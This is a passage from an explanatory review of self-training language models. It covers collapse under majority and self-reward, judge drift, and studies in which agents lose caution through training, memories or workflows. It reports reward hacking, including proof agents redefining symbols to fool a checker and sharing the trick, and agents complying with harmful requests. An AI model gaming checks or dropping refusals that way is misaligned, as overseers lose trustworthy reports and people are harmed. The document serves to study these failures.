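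To rule out the training settings as the cause, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's original second-stage training data. The 7B model's score rose to 60.6. The 13B model's score stayed at 65.3, whereas one round of synthetic text had lowered it to 64.5. In another control, the 7B model reached 66.3 after training on first-stage data, which is higher than the original 13B model's score. That figure is hard to believe and may be a mistake.

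The quality of the generated text seems to have mattered more than its variety. Variety declined over the rounds but had no consistent relationship with task scores. GPT-4o compared passages as potential training data and chose the original text over the 7B model's unprompted text 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

### Do successful pipelines depend on human design?

The OLMo-2 experiments support only part of the study's conclusion that successful self-improvement depends on human-designed pipelines. Unselective generation failed for these models over three rounds, but the experiments did not test any of the pipelines described as successful in the study. A direct test would start with the same OLMo-2 models and add one component at a time, such as task-specific prompts or a program that checks answers.

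The successful studies also differ in what the model practises. A model may get better at mathematics by training on more solutions to mathematics problems, while a model trained on general text has no particular skill to improve. The OLMo-2 experiment cannot separate this explanation from the effect of human design.

The conclusion has some independent support. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that, in a simplified setting, no estimation method can prevent collapse without outside intervention. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues found that accuracy fell consistently when most of the training data were synthetic, and that realistic data curation only partly reduced the effect.

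"Human-designed" also covers arrangements with very different risks of drift. If a person writes a program to check arithmetic, retraining the model cannot change which answers the program accepts, but if the person designs a pipeline in which the model judges its own answers, the standard can change along with the model.

### Lost content and changed concepts

Most evidence of model collapse concerns the loss of rare content, whereas semantic drift usually involves redefining a category. Dropping "Philippa" from a list of women's names makes the list less complete, while adding "tulip" changes the rule for what belongs on it.

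Value drift and concept drift can overlap when the concept is a normative one, such as harm. Suppose a model's training text seldom mentions carers who steal from the people they look after. If the model stops writing about such cases, models trained on its output may no longer recognise them as harm. Their concept of harm would then cover less, even though they treat common cases such as assault and fraud as before. Shumailov and colleagues similarly warn that rare events often matter to marginalised groups, so losing them could make a model's predictions less fair.

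Their language-model experiments did not test this, and few studies of collapse do. *Technohybridism* (2026) observes that this research examines the distribution of a model's outputs in terms of model quality. The OLMo-2 study reports only an overall score for each of its six tests, with no separate result for judgements about harm or honesty. Exceptions include work, cited by Keisha and colleagues, that found that training on synthetic data amplifies bias.

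A more direct experiment would have every generation of the model judge the same common and rare cases, and compare its answers with human labels made before the loop began. A drop in accuracy on only the rare cases would suggest that the model had lost content. If the model also began to call harmless actions harmful, or to excuse common kinds of harm, its criterion would probably have changed.

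It is also unclear how well retained human data would protect such concepts, since the data can preserve only what they contain. A developer might keep all the original web text but none of the examples that taught the model which requests to refuse. The model could then still predict human writing well while its refusals changed.

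## Language models rewarded by their own judgement

Some models select which of their own outputs to learn from, either by grading the outputs or by checking how often they agree with each other. Most collapse experiments don't include this selection step. Selection can replace worse outputs with better ones, but the model that judges which are better changes in every round.

### Generating, grading and training

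A self-rewarding model starts as a language model that has already learned from human examples how to follow instructions and grade answers. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out three steps that make up each round:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores the answers, and the program pairs higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones.
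3. A training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran this loop for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, using a grading prompt that awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance and completeness. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, and the share of the model's answers it preferred rose from 6.0% to 19.7%. The answers also became 42% longer, and model judges tend to favour longer answers, but the length-corrected share also rose, from 8.7% to 19.9%.

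The training signal weakened as the gap between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by a separate model, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so it learns little when they are nearly alike. The loop can then stall even if the model's standard for judging answers hasn't changed.

A model trained with DPO contains a second, implicit reward, which is higher for answers that training has made more likely. In experiments with Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues found that this reward and the model's own grading ranked about half of all answer pairs differently, as would be expected by chance. The rate of disagreement on new pairs was 49.5% after one round and 52.5% after three.

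On pairs from the previous round, the implicit reward usually matches the grades that the earlier version of the model gave. The 48% to 50% disagreement on those pairs therefore suggests that the current judge would reverse many of the earlier version's preferences. The judge might have improved, drifted, or been unreliable from the start, and these rates alone don't show which.

### Rewarding the majority answer

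For questions with a short final answer, agreement can replace grading. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics:

1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 questions.
2. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 if it isn't.
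3. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model moves on to the next 16 questions.

The researchers trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. With each collection, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of them, it essentially matched the peak reached by training on the true answers.

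The third collection, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. A model trained on the true answers kept improving. By the end, the model trained on its own judgement was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward because all the solutions then agree.

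The reward was always for agreement with the majority, but the model determined the majority, so what counted as correct changed as the model did.

A collapsed model may still be able to work out the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority reward. When asked for the mass of sucrose in a solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel but again answered 0, and both solutions earned full reward.

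### A question with two answers

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its solutions and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. In a majority vote over 32 solutions, the wrong answer wins about 84% of the time, the right answer wins about 9% of the time, and the rest are ties.

When the wrong answer wins the vote, the average reward is about 0.6. Each wrong solution earns 0.4 more than average and each right one 0.6 less, so the update makes the wrong answer more common. The table shows the case where the wrong answer wins every vote and each round multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by 1.5. The last column shows what would happen if the reward depended on the true answer instead.

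| Rounds completed | Right answers, majority reward | Average majority reward | Right answers, true-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.60 | 40% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.77 | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.92 | 84% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 | 97% |

The average reward climbs to nearly 1 under both schemes, so someone watching only the reward could not tell them apart. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1 under majority reward, whether or not that answer is correct.

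### Errors that cancel out

In one experiment, majority reward raised the share of problems on which the most common of 64 answers was correct from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not have happened if every question behaved like the one above, because training would have left each majority answer unchanged, whether right or wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that all the questions in a batch change the same weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76. They calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

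Training a model on its own labels works if the errors in those labels have little in common. The part of the update that correct labels share grows in proportion to the number of questions. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 64 questions to 256 roughly quadruples the shared part but only doubles the effect of the errors.

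Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels in two ways and measured how closely the resulting update matched the direction of the update from uncorrupted labels. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and negative values mean the update points away. Randomly reversing about 20% of the labels left the value at 1.01, which is 1 within sampling error. Reversing the same share by targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions reduced it to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way reduced it to −0.13.

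Majority votes on maths problems behaved like the random errors, but a judge's preferences may not. For example, a model that rates confident answers as more honest can make the same mistake on every prompt, which a larger batch will not cancel out. As in NELL, shared errors can look like independent agreement. How much this matters depends on the preference. A learned reward model scored 0.98 on the same scale, while rewarding length alone scored −0.42.

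Although the errors in the majority reward mostly cancelled out, rewarding true answers worked better over a whole run. After 20 steps, majority-answer accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority reward and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster across steps than purely random errors would.

Wilson and colleagues' results cover a short run of 26 steps, or about 6,700 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' model reached its peak accuracy on DAPO after between 6,400 and 9,600 questions, and later collapsed. The cancellation of errors can explain the early gains, but Wilson and colleagues did not study the stage at which the collapse occurred.

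### A mathematical guarantee for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most optimistic case, proving that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. In its version of self-rewarding, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives that answer. Each update raises this reward while keeping the new model close to the previous one.

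They first show why a single round may fail. On the hardest problems, the failure rate is at least roughly:

√(κ × log(number of candidate models) / number of samples)

Here κ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. The value of 1/p is about 1.7 when p is 60%, but a million for a long answer with a probability of one in a million. A model that spreads its probability over many answers therefore needs a great many samples.

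The effect of a bad starting value of κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round. The proof assumes that the set of models the training can produce includes the ideal one. It also assumes that in every round, and for every prompt, the most likely answer has at least some minimum probability and is more likely than the second most likely answer by at least some minimum margin.

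None of these assumptions concerns whether the most likely answer is correct. In the single-round result, failure means that the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% or less. In the simplest version of the update, each round squares the answers' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. For the question with two answers, this raises the wrong answer's probability from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds, which counts as success by this definition.

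In Komachi and colleagues' analysis of word-list programs, a loop was drifting when its starting point stopped influencing its results. Here, that loss of influence is meant to be an advantage. But although the first model's uncertainty fades, its preference between the two answers grows stronger. The theorem supports self-rewarding when the model already favours good answers and only needs to give them more consistently. It also uses the model's own probabilities in place of written grading, so it does not cover a judge whose grading criteria change.

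### One model as writer and judge

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (October 2026) tested what happens when one model learns both to write programs and to evaluate them. They added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and trained them on 311 programming problems. In one run, the model learned only from whether its programs passed their tests. In the other, it also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair programs that had failed.

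They used KL divergence to measure how far each model had moved. It compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs and is zero if those probabilities are identical. The table shows the results after five rounds. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that neither run used for training.

| | Tests only | Tests, comparison and repair |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
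| Programs that passed during training | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| HumanEval, single attempt | 79.6% | 77.1% |

The original model also scored 79.6% on HumanEval. The second model's training score kept rising, reaching 69.6% after a sixth round, but its HumanEval score stayed below its starting level. Its programs also became much shorter during training, perhaps because each answer in the comparison task was a single token.

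The KL result is much stronger evidence than the HumanEval result. The HumanEval gap of 2.6 percentage points is about four problems, and the researchers ran each version only once. The second model also received more training updates, which could explain some of its movement.

The experiment provides little evidence about drifting judgement, because the reward always came from the tests. Comparison had a twentieth of the weight of repair, and the model's verdicts never decided which programs it learned from. The experiment does suggest that learning to evaluate can interfere with learning to write when both use the same weights. Batjargal and Tomuro propose adding separate weights for the two tasks.

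A score can also rise without wider progress even when each output is tested reliably. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), cited by Batjargal and Tomuro, studied agents that repeatedly revised code to raise a score. In 73.8% of runs on GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and 46.8% of runs on general algorithms, the reward improved without a corresponding gain on held-out tests. The gap between reward and held-out performance widened as optimisation continued.

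Another study they cite, by Choi and colleagues, comes closer to semantic drift. One part of a system created bugs and another learned to fix them. The system got better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing bugs in human-written code, as the bugs it practised on became less like the ones people write.

### A toy model of judge and policy

A researcher needs to know the true quality of every output to observe a judge drifting. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a world small enough to allow this. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs, and each has a fixed quality score. One small neural network, the policy, produces sequences. Another, the judge, gets some initial training on true quality scores, then scores the policy's sequences and keeps learning from them.

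True quality rose in the first round and then almost stopped improving, while the judge's scores continued to rise. By the third round the policy was producing nearly the same sequence every time, so the judge was learning from a narrower and narrower set of examples. The judge's ranking of all 4,096 sequences became much less accurate.

Sarr then tried several changes. In the table below, accuracy is the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true ranking, where 1 is perfect.

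| Version | True quality at the end | Judge's accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updated with every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Judge never updated | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Same, with corrections from a few true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Several judges, averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge continually corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

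Freezing the judge prevented it from drifting but hardly improved the outputs, because the policy could still exploit its original mistakes. Updating the judge less often helped considerably. Averaging several judges helped mainly by avoiding one unusually bad run, and the judges still drifted together.

The best result required continual access to the true quality, which real systems rarely have, but it shows that the policy could have achieved more than it did in the other versions. The experiment used no language or prompts, so its numbers can't be used to estimate how quickly a large model's judge would drift.

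### Fixed and moving references

Many remedies compare the model with some version of itself. A common one is a KL penalty, which subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the reward, where the divergence is measured from a reference model. For a fixed reward, the best model under this penalty gives each answer the probability:

new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / λ)

With λ at about 2.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by 1.5 relative to the reference. In the question with two answers, if the reference is always the original model, the wrong answer's probability stops rising at 69%. If each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, this limits how fast the model drifts but not how far, and the probability reaches 99% after ten rounds, as in the earlier table.

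A drawback of a fixed reference is that it would also hold a correct majority at 69%. It also has little effect if λ is small. Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and their model still collapsed. Batjargal and Tomuro used a stronger penalty, measured from the frozen original, for the model that also learned comparison and repair, but that model moved about 34 times as far as the other one.

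Newer methods use earlier versions of the model in other ways. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) presents AnchorLoop, in which one agent writes tasks and another is trained by majority reward to solve them. The method compares the solver's answers with those of a frozen copy from the previous round. The table lists it alongside remedies from the studies above.

| Source | Reference | When the reference changes | Measured effect |
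|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The model's second internal reward | At every step | 14% gain in length-corrected win rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers from the initial model | Never | Win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding |
| Liao and colleagues | Majority answers from the previous round's copy | Every round | 2.5 points higher in maths, 2.7 to 2.8 in general reasoning |
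| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority answers from the original model | Never | Much more stable training, with similar accuracy |
| Shafayat and colleagues | A small set of questions with true answers | Never | Training stops near peak accuracy |

Zhou and colleagues train the two internal rewards to agree, and use only the pairs on which they do. This removes much of the noise, but both rewards come from the model being trained, so neither is a fixed standard. If both score longer answers higher, training on their agreement will strengthen that bias. The researchers evidently saw this risk and added a separate length penalty, which they could do because they already knew about the bias.

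Two methods for majority reward also rely on the model's own answers, with no outside information about which answer is right. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks whether the model's answers agree across rephrased versions of a question. Its majority answers stayed accurate in training runs where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. The check can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer each time. *RESTRAIN* penalises overconfident solutions and gives less weight to questions on which the model's answers disagree.

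Wang and colleagues take many of their rejected answers from the initial model. They then train a temporary "future" model on the resulting pairs and use its best answers as the preferred ones. This keeps the preferred and rejected answers distinct, so the training signal does not fade. Although the initial model's answers come from outside the loop, they cannot keep the model close to where it started, because it is trained to move away from them. The current model still grades every answer, and its standard can shift. Having a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, do the grading substantially improved the results, while a smaller version of that judge did about as well as self-grading.

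AnchorLoop compares the solver with an earlier copy of itself, which is also updated as training continues. Despite the method's name, this comparison tends to push the solver away from its earlier answers. Suppose the solver gives answer A four times, B twice and C twice, and the previous copy's majority answer was B. Ordinary majority reward would penalise B and C equally. AnchorLoop takes each answer's agreement with the new majority, subtracts its agreement with the old one, and mixes the result with the ordinary signal. At the default setting, A receives a signal of about +0.9, C about −0.6 and B about −1.3. The method thus penalises the solver most for repeating its former answer, even if that answer was right.

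Updating the copy each round seems to have done no harm in the published runs, which tested the solver on questions with known answers. After three rounds, the average maths score was 55.2 with the updated copy as the reference and 53.0 with the original model. Three rounds may be too few for a slow drift to appear. AnchorLoop also penalises KL divergence from the original model, which gives it one fixed reference. Liao and colleagues note that the comparison with the copy measures agreement, not correctness.

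Labels from the original model stay fixed during training. Because they differ between questions, the model cannot earn full reward by giving one answer to everything. But wrong labels are never corrected, and the labels also become less useful for learning. After 20 steps in Wilson and colleagues' run, 33% of the original model's labels were correct, compared with 35% of the current model's. Yet the original model's labels provided only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's.

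Only the small set of true answers in the table provides outside information about correctness. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to choose when to stop. A judge of harm or honesty would need a comparable set of cases labelled by people before training began.

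## Agents whose caution erodes as they learn from experience

Most self-training experiments measure whether a model gets better at mathematics or code, and few measure how it responds to harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of agents before and after they learned from experience. They call self-improvement with unintended and harmful results "misevolution". Some of their agents retrained their own weights, while others stored memories, built tools or reorganised the steps of their work. The agents generally became better at their tasks and less cautious.

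### A model that sets its own problems

One of the systems they tested was Absolute-Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, designed so that a single language model writes coding problems and also solves them. It can start from one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. Each round has four steps:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier problems and proposes a new program with an input.
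2. Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system discards programs that fail, give varying results or use certain risky packages.
3. The model solves problems in which one part is missing. It predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model in both roles.

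The model receives a reward of 1 for each correct solution. For each problem it proposes, it receives 1 minus the share of attempts that solve the problem, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75, for example. This rule steers the model toward proposing problems it can only just solve. One 7-billion-parameter model's average maths score rose by 15.2 points after this training, even though it had practised only on code.

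Python serves as an anchor here, but only for correctness. No step in the loop measures how the model responds to a harmful request.

Shao and colleagues measured that separately, using the published Absolute-Zero models and the models those were trained from. They tested the models on HarmBench, which contains 400 harmful requests, and SALAD-Bench, which contains more than 21,000. They also tested the coding models on RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code.

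| Model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| 14B general | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| 7B coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The first model's drop on HarmBench was 18 answers out of 400, which could partly be chance. The evidence is stronger because every model became less safe on every test. All four started as base models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had less caution to lose than a chat model.

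Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps to see how the change developed. Safety declined gradually.

An agent that learned to use a computer by practising on tasks it had previously failed also became less cautious. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it opened an image editor and started work. The share of risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall. It rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks with phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with CAPTCHAs.

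### Self-made and ordinary training data

Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that Absolute-Zero had generated and found nothing overtly harmful. They then trained the original 7B coding model to imitate the correct solutions. The share of its HarmBench answers that were safe fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the full self-play loop. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to perform well at tasks may be a main cause of the decline. But both versions learned from the model's own data, so the comparison doesn't show whether it matters who produced the data.

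Training on ordinary data that a model did not generate itself can have the same effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on harmless public datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers written by people, weakened refusals in 18 of the 21 versions that used it in the main experiment, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points.

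Not all narrow training causes it, either. Training on medical exam questions or on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset changed compliance by only a few points in every model but one. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept its refusals after training on the same data in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The two studies probably differ in their training settings or safety tests.

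Compliance also varies by chance. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found variation between models that had received the same training. A five-point loss in a single self-training run is therefore weak evidence that self-training erodes caution.

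*Safety for Whom?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of self-made data. Safety training usually includes some harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. When the researchers replaced answers from an outside source with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe answers to harmful requests rose modestly. The change of source evidently made the model more willing to answer in general, which was partly an improvement. A direct test of Absolute-Zero would apply the same training method to a matched set of problems written by people.

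This erosion looks more like a side effect that accumulates with training than a process that feeds on itself, as the errors in a word list do. In Absolute-Zero, a model that has become less cautious still receives coding problems and earns rewards only for code, so its lost caution does not obviously lead to further loss. The erosion still counts as value drift, even if the model's concept of harm has not changed.

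### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may comply with a harmful request because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it does but answers anyway. Measuring how often it refuses does not show which has happened. Cao and colleagues separated the two cases with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They fitted each probe to a chat model before any further training, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions as a fixed reference.

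They took readings at the end of the user's request and just before the model began its answer. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in all 138 versions as in the originals. This was true even of a version that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

Just before the answer, however, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other versions. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 at this point in the original Llama model. In a version trained on a general instruction dataset, the score was 0.52 and the model wrote a plan for the robbery. In a version trained on maths problems, the score was 1.01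 and the model refused.

These models, then, retained the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer led as reliably to a refusal, so a developer repairing them would not need to reteach the distinction from scratch.

The evidence has limits. A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Most of the harmful requests were flagrant, so the probe could miss a change in how a model classifies borderline cases. On requests from sources that were not in the probe's training data, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation even at the end of the request. Finally, all 138 versions learned by imitation, whereas Absolute-Zero uses reinforcement learning, so its models might have changed differently.

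### Memories of successful work

When an agent learns only through stored notes, its weights stay the same, so the model keeps whatever it has learned about harm. Its behaviour can still change a great deal. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice on 50 real software problems. After each round, the agent summarised the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, it solved 60% of the problems, up from 46%.

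They then gave the agent the 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the notes and 54.4% with the notes. The share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its answers with the notes were neither clear refusals nor successes.

The prompt with the notes also told the agent to use them in its task, and it was much longer than the original. Either difference could have contributed to the drop. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length in a separate study of seven models. Their agents built up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then faced harmful ones. For comparison, the researchers replaced the memories with an equal length of extra system instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks on which the agents behaved unsafely.

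| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the change. In the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that most of the memories responsible described how to carry out a task. For instance, a household agent might remember how to light something, which is harmless unless someone asks it to start a fire. Memories of completed tasks contain many examples of acting and almost none of declining. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe, even though each one was harmless.

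Safety fell early in these experiments and did not recover. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with misleading or contaminated memories, also found that agents were significantly safer without access to their memories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included memory and tool tests modelled on Shao and colleagues' work in a wider assessment of AI risks.

### One undeserved refund

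Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, with language models playing everyone involved. Each round worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer described a problem or asked about a company policy.
2. The agent received the message together with its memory, which listed how often each type of action had succeeded and gave examples of past successes and failures.
3. It chose an action, such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund, and wrote a reply.
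4. Another model rated the reply, and the rating went into the agent's memory.

Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 50. Between rounds 50 and 60, it gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating. At round 60 its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had begun to associate refunds with high ratings, and it came to prefer refunds regardless of what the customer had asked.

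A small memory makes such a jump possible. Suppose the agent has explained a policy 30 times and received a high rating 18 times, a success rate of 60%. If its only refund also received a high rating, refunds have a success rate of 100%. The agent now has a reason to give another refund, which will probably please the customer and strengthen the record for refunds. It also explains policies less often, so it gathers little evidence that explaining works. As with NELL's "persistent cookies", but unlike in Absolute-Zero's loop, one accepted mistake becomes evidence for more of the same kind.

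The experiment illustrates the effect more than it measures it. The published curve comes from a single simulation, and the test has only ten questions, so each answer moves the result by ten points. The instructions printed for the rating model are also from a different test, in which a customer rewards a salesperson for lying, so it is unclear how refunds came to be rated highly in the simulation.

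A larger test used memories written by the researchers. In one of its 40 cases, the memory recorded a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining policy. When a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?", Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. Across seven models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without them. The test shows that models will follow a badly biased record, but it doesn't measure how often real use would produce one.

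Some models were less likely to follow the misleading record when the stakes were higher. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in all ten customer service cases but in none of the ten financial ones. In one medical case, the memory recorded that users disliked being sent to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to rest and breathe deeply, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance.

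### Choosing the most complete answer

Caution can also fall because of how an agent organises its work. Shao and colleagues used a program that searches for better sequences of steps to improve a coding agent. In the best sequence it found, the model writes three answers and then chooses one. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although its weights had not changed and it had no memories.

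The selection step tended to prefer the most complete program. If the three answers were independent and the agent refused only when all three were refusals, the expected refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 5%, which is close to the observed rate. The answers were probably not independent, so this is only a rough explanation, but it shows how choosing between several attempts can remove most refusals without making any single attempt less cautious.

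The tests of tool-building are harder to interpret as evidence of eroding caution. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents first had an opportunity to build a tool and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of their attempts at the second task were unsafe. The tests included no comparison with the same agents before they started building tools, so this result measures a risk but cannot show whether the agents became less cautious.

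### Partial remedies

Shao and colleagues tried to restore the lost caution in several ways. They trained the 7B general model from Absolute-Zero toward safe responses, using 1,000 pairs of answers from a human-preference dataset. They gave the agents with memories a note saying that the memories were for reference only and that the agents must decide for themselves. They told the workflow's selection step to avoid unsafe answers.

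| Agent and measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trained model, safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Coding agent with memories, refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agents with hand-written memories, unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Coding agent with new workflow, refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Safety training recovered 13 of the 18 safe answers that the model had lost, though the true effect is uncertain with numbers this small. It also reintroduced human-supplied data into a system meant to work without it, and the model might lose safe answers again if self-training resumed. The added instructions recovered only about a quarter of what the other agents had lost, but they were easy to add, and the note about memories did not reduce the coding agent's success on ordinary software problems.

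Another approach is to store refusals as well as completed tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that this made agents safer when they received a mix of harmless and harmful requests, but the agents also began to refuse harmless ones. *MemEvoBench* reports that safety instructions alone worked less well than letting an agent correct its memories and look up outside information when it is uncertain.

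For weight updates, *DataShield* (2026) scores each training example by how far it shifts a model's internal activity towards compliance. On several tests, models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from ordinary datasets were safer than before training. In a self-training loop, the filter would have to run in every round, as the successful drift filter for word lists did, because later examples do not exist at the start. *RefusalGuard* constrains training to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. It kept models much safer than standard training did, with competitive maths scores.

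### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in groups can learn from one another's records as well as their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true, without changing the text that the checker examined. It saved the trick to its memory for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

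It is hard to tell from such incidents how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade code that singled out particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent was counted as cheating if it made the faulty test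 pass.

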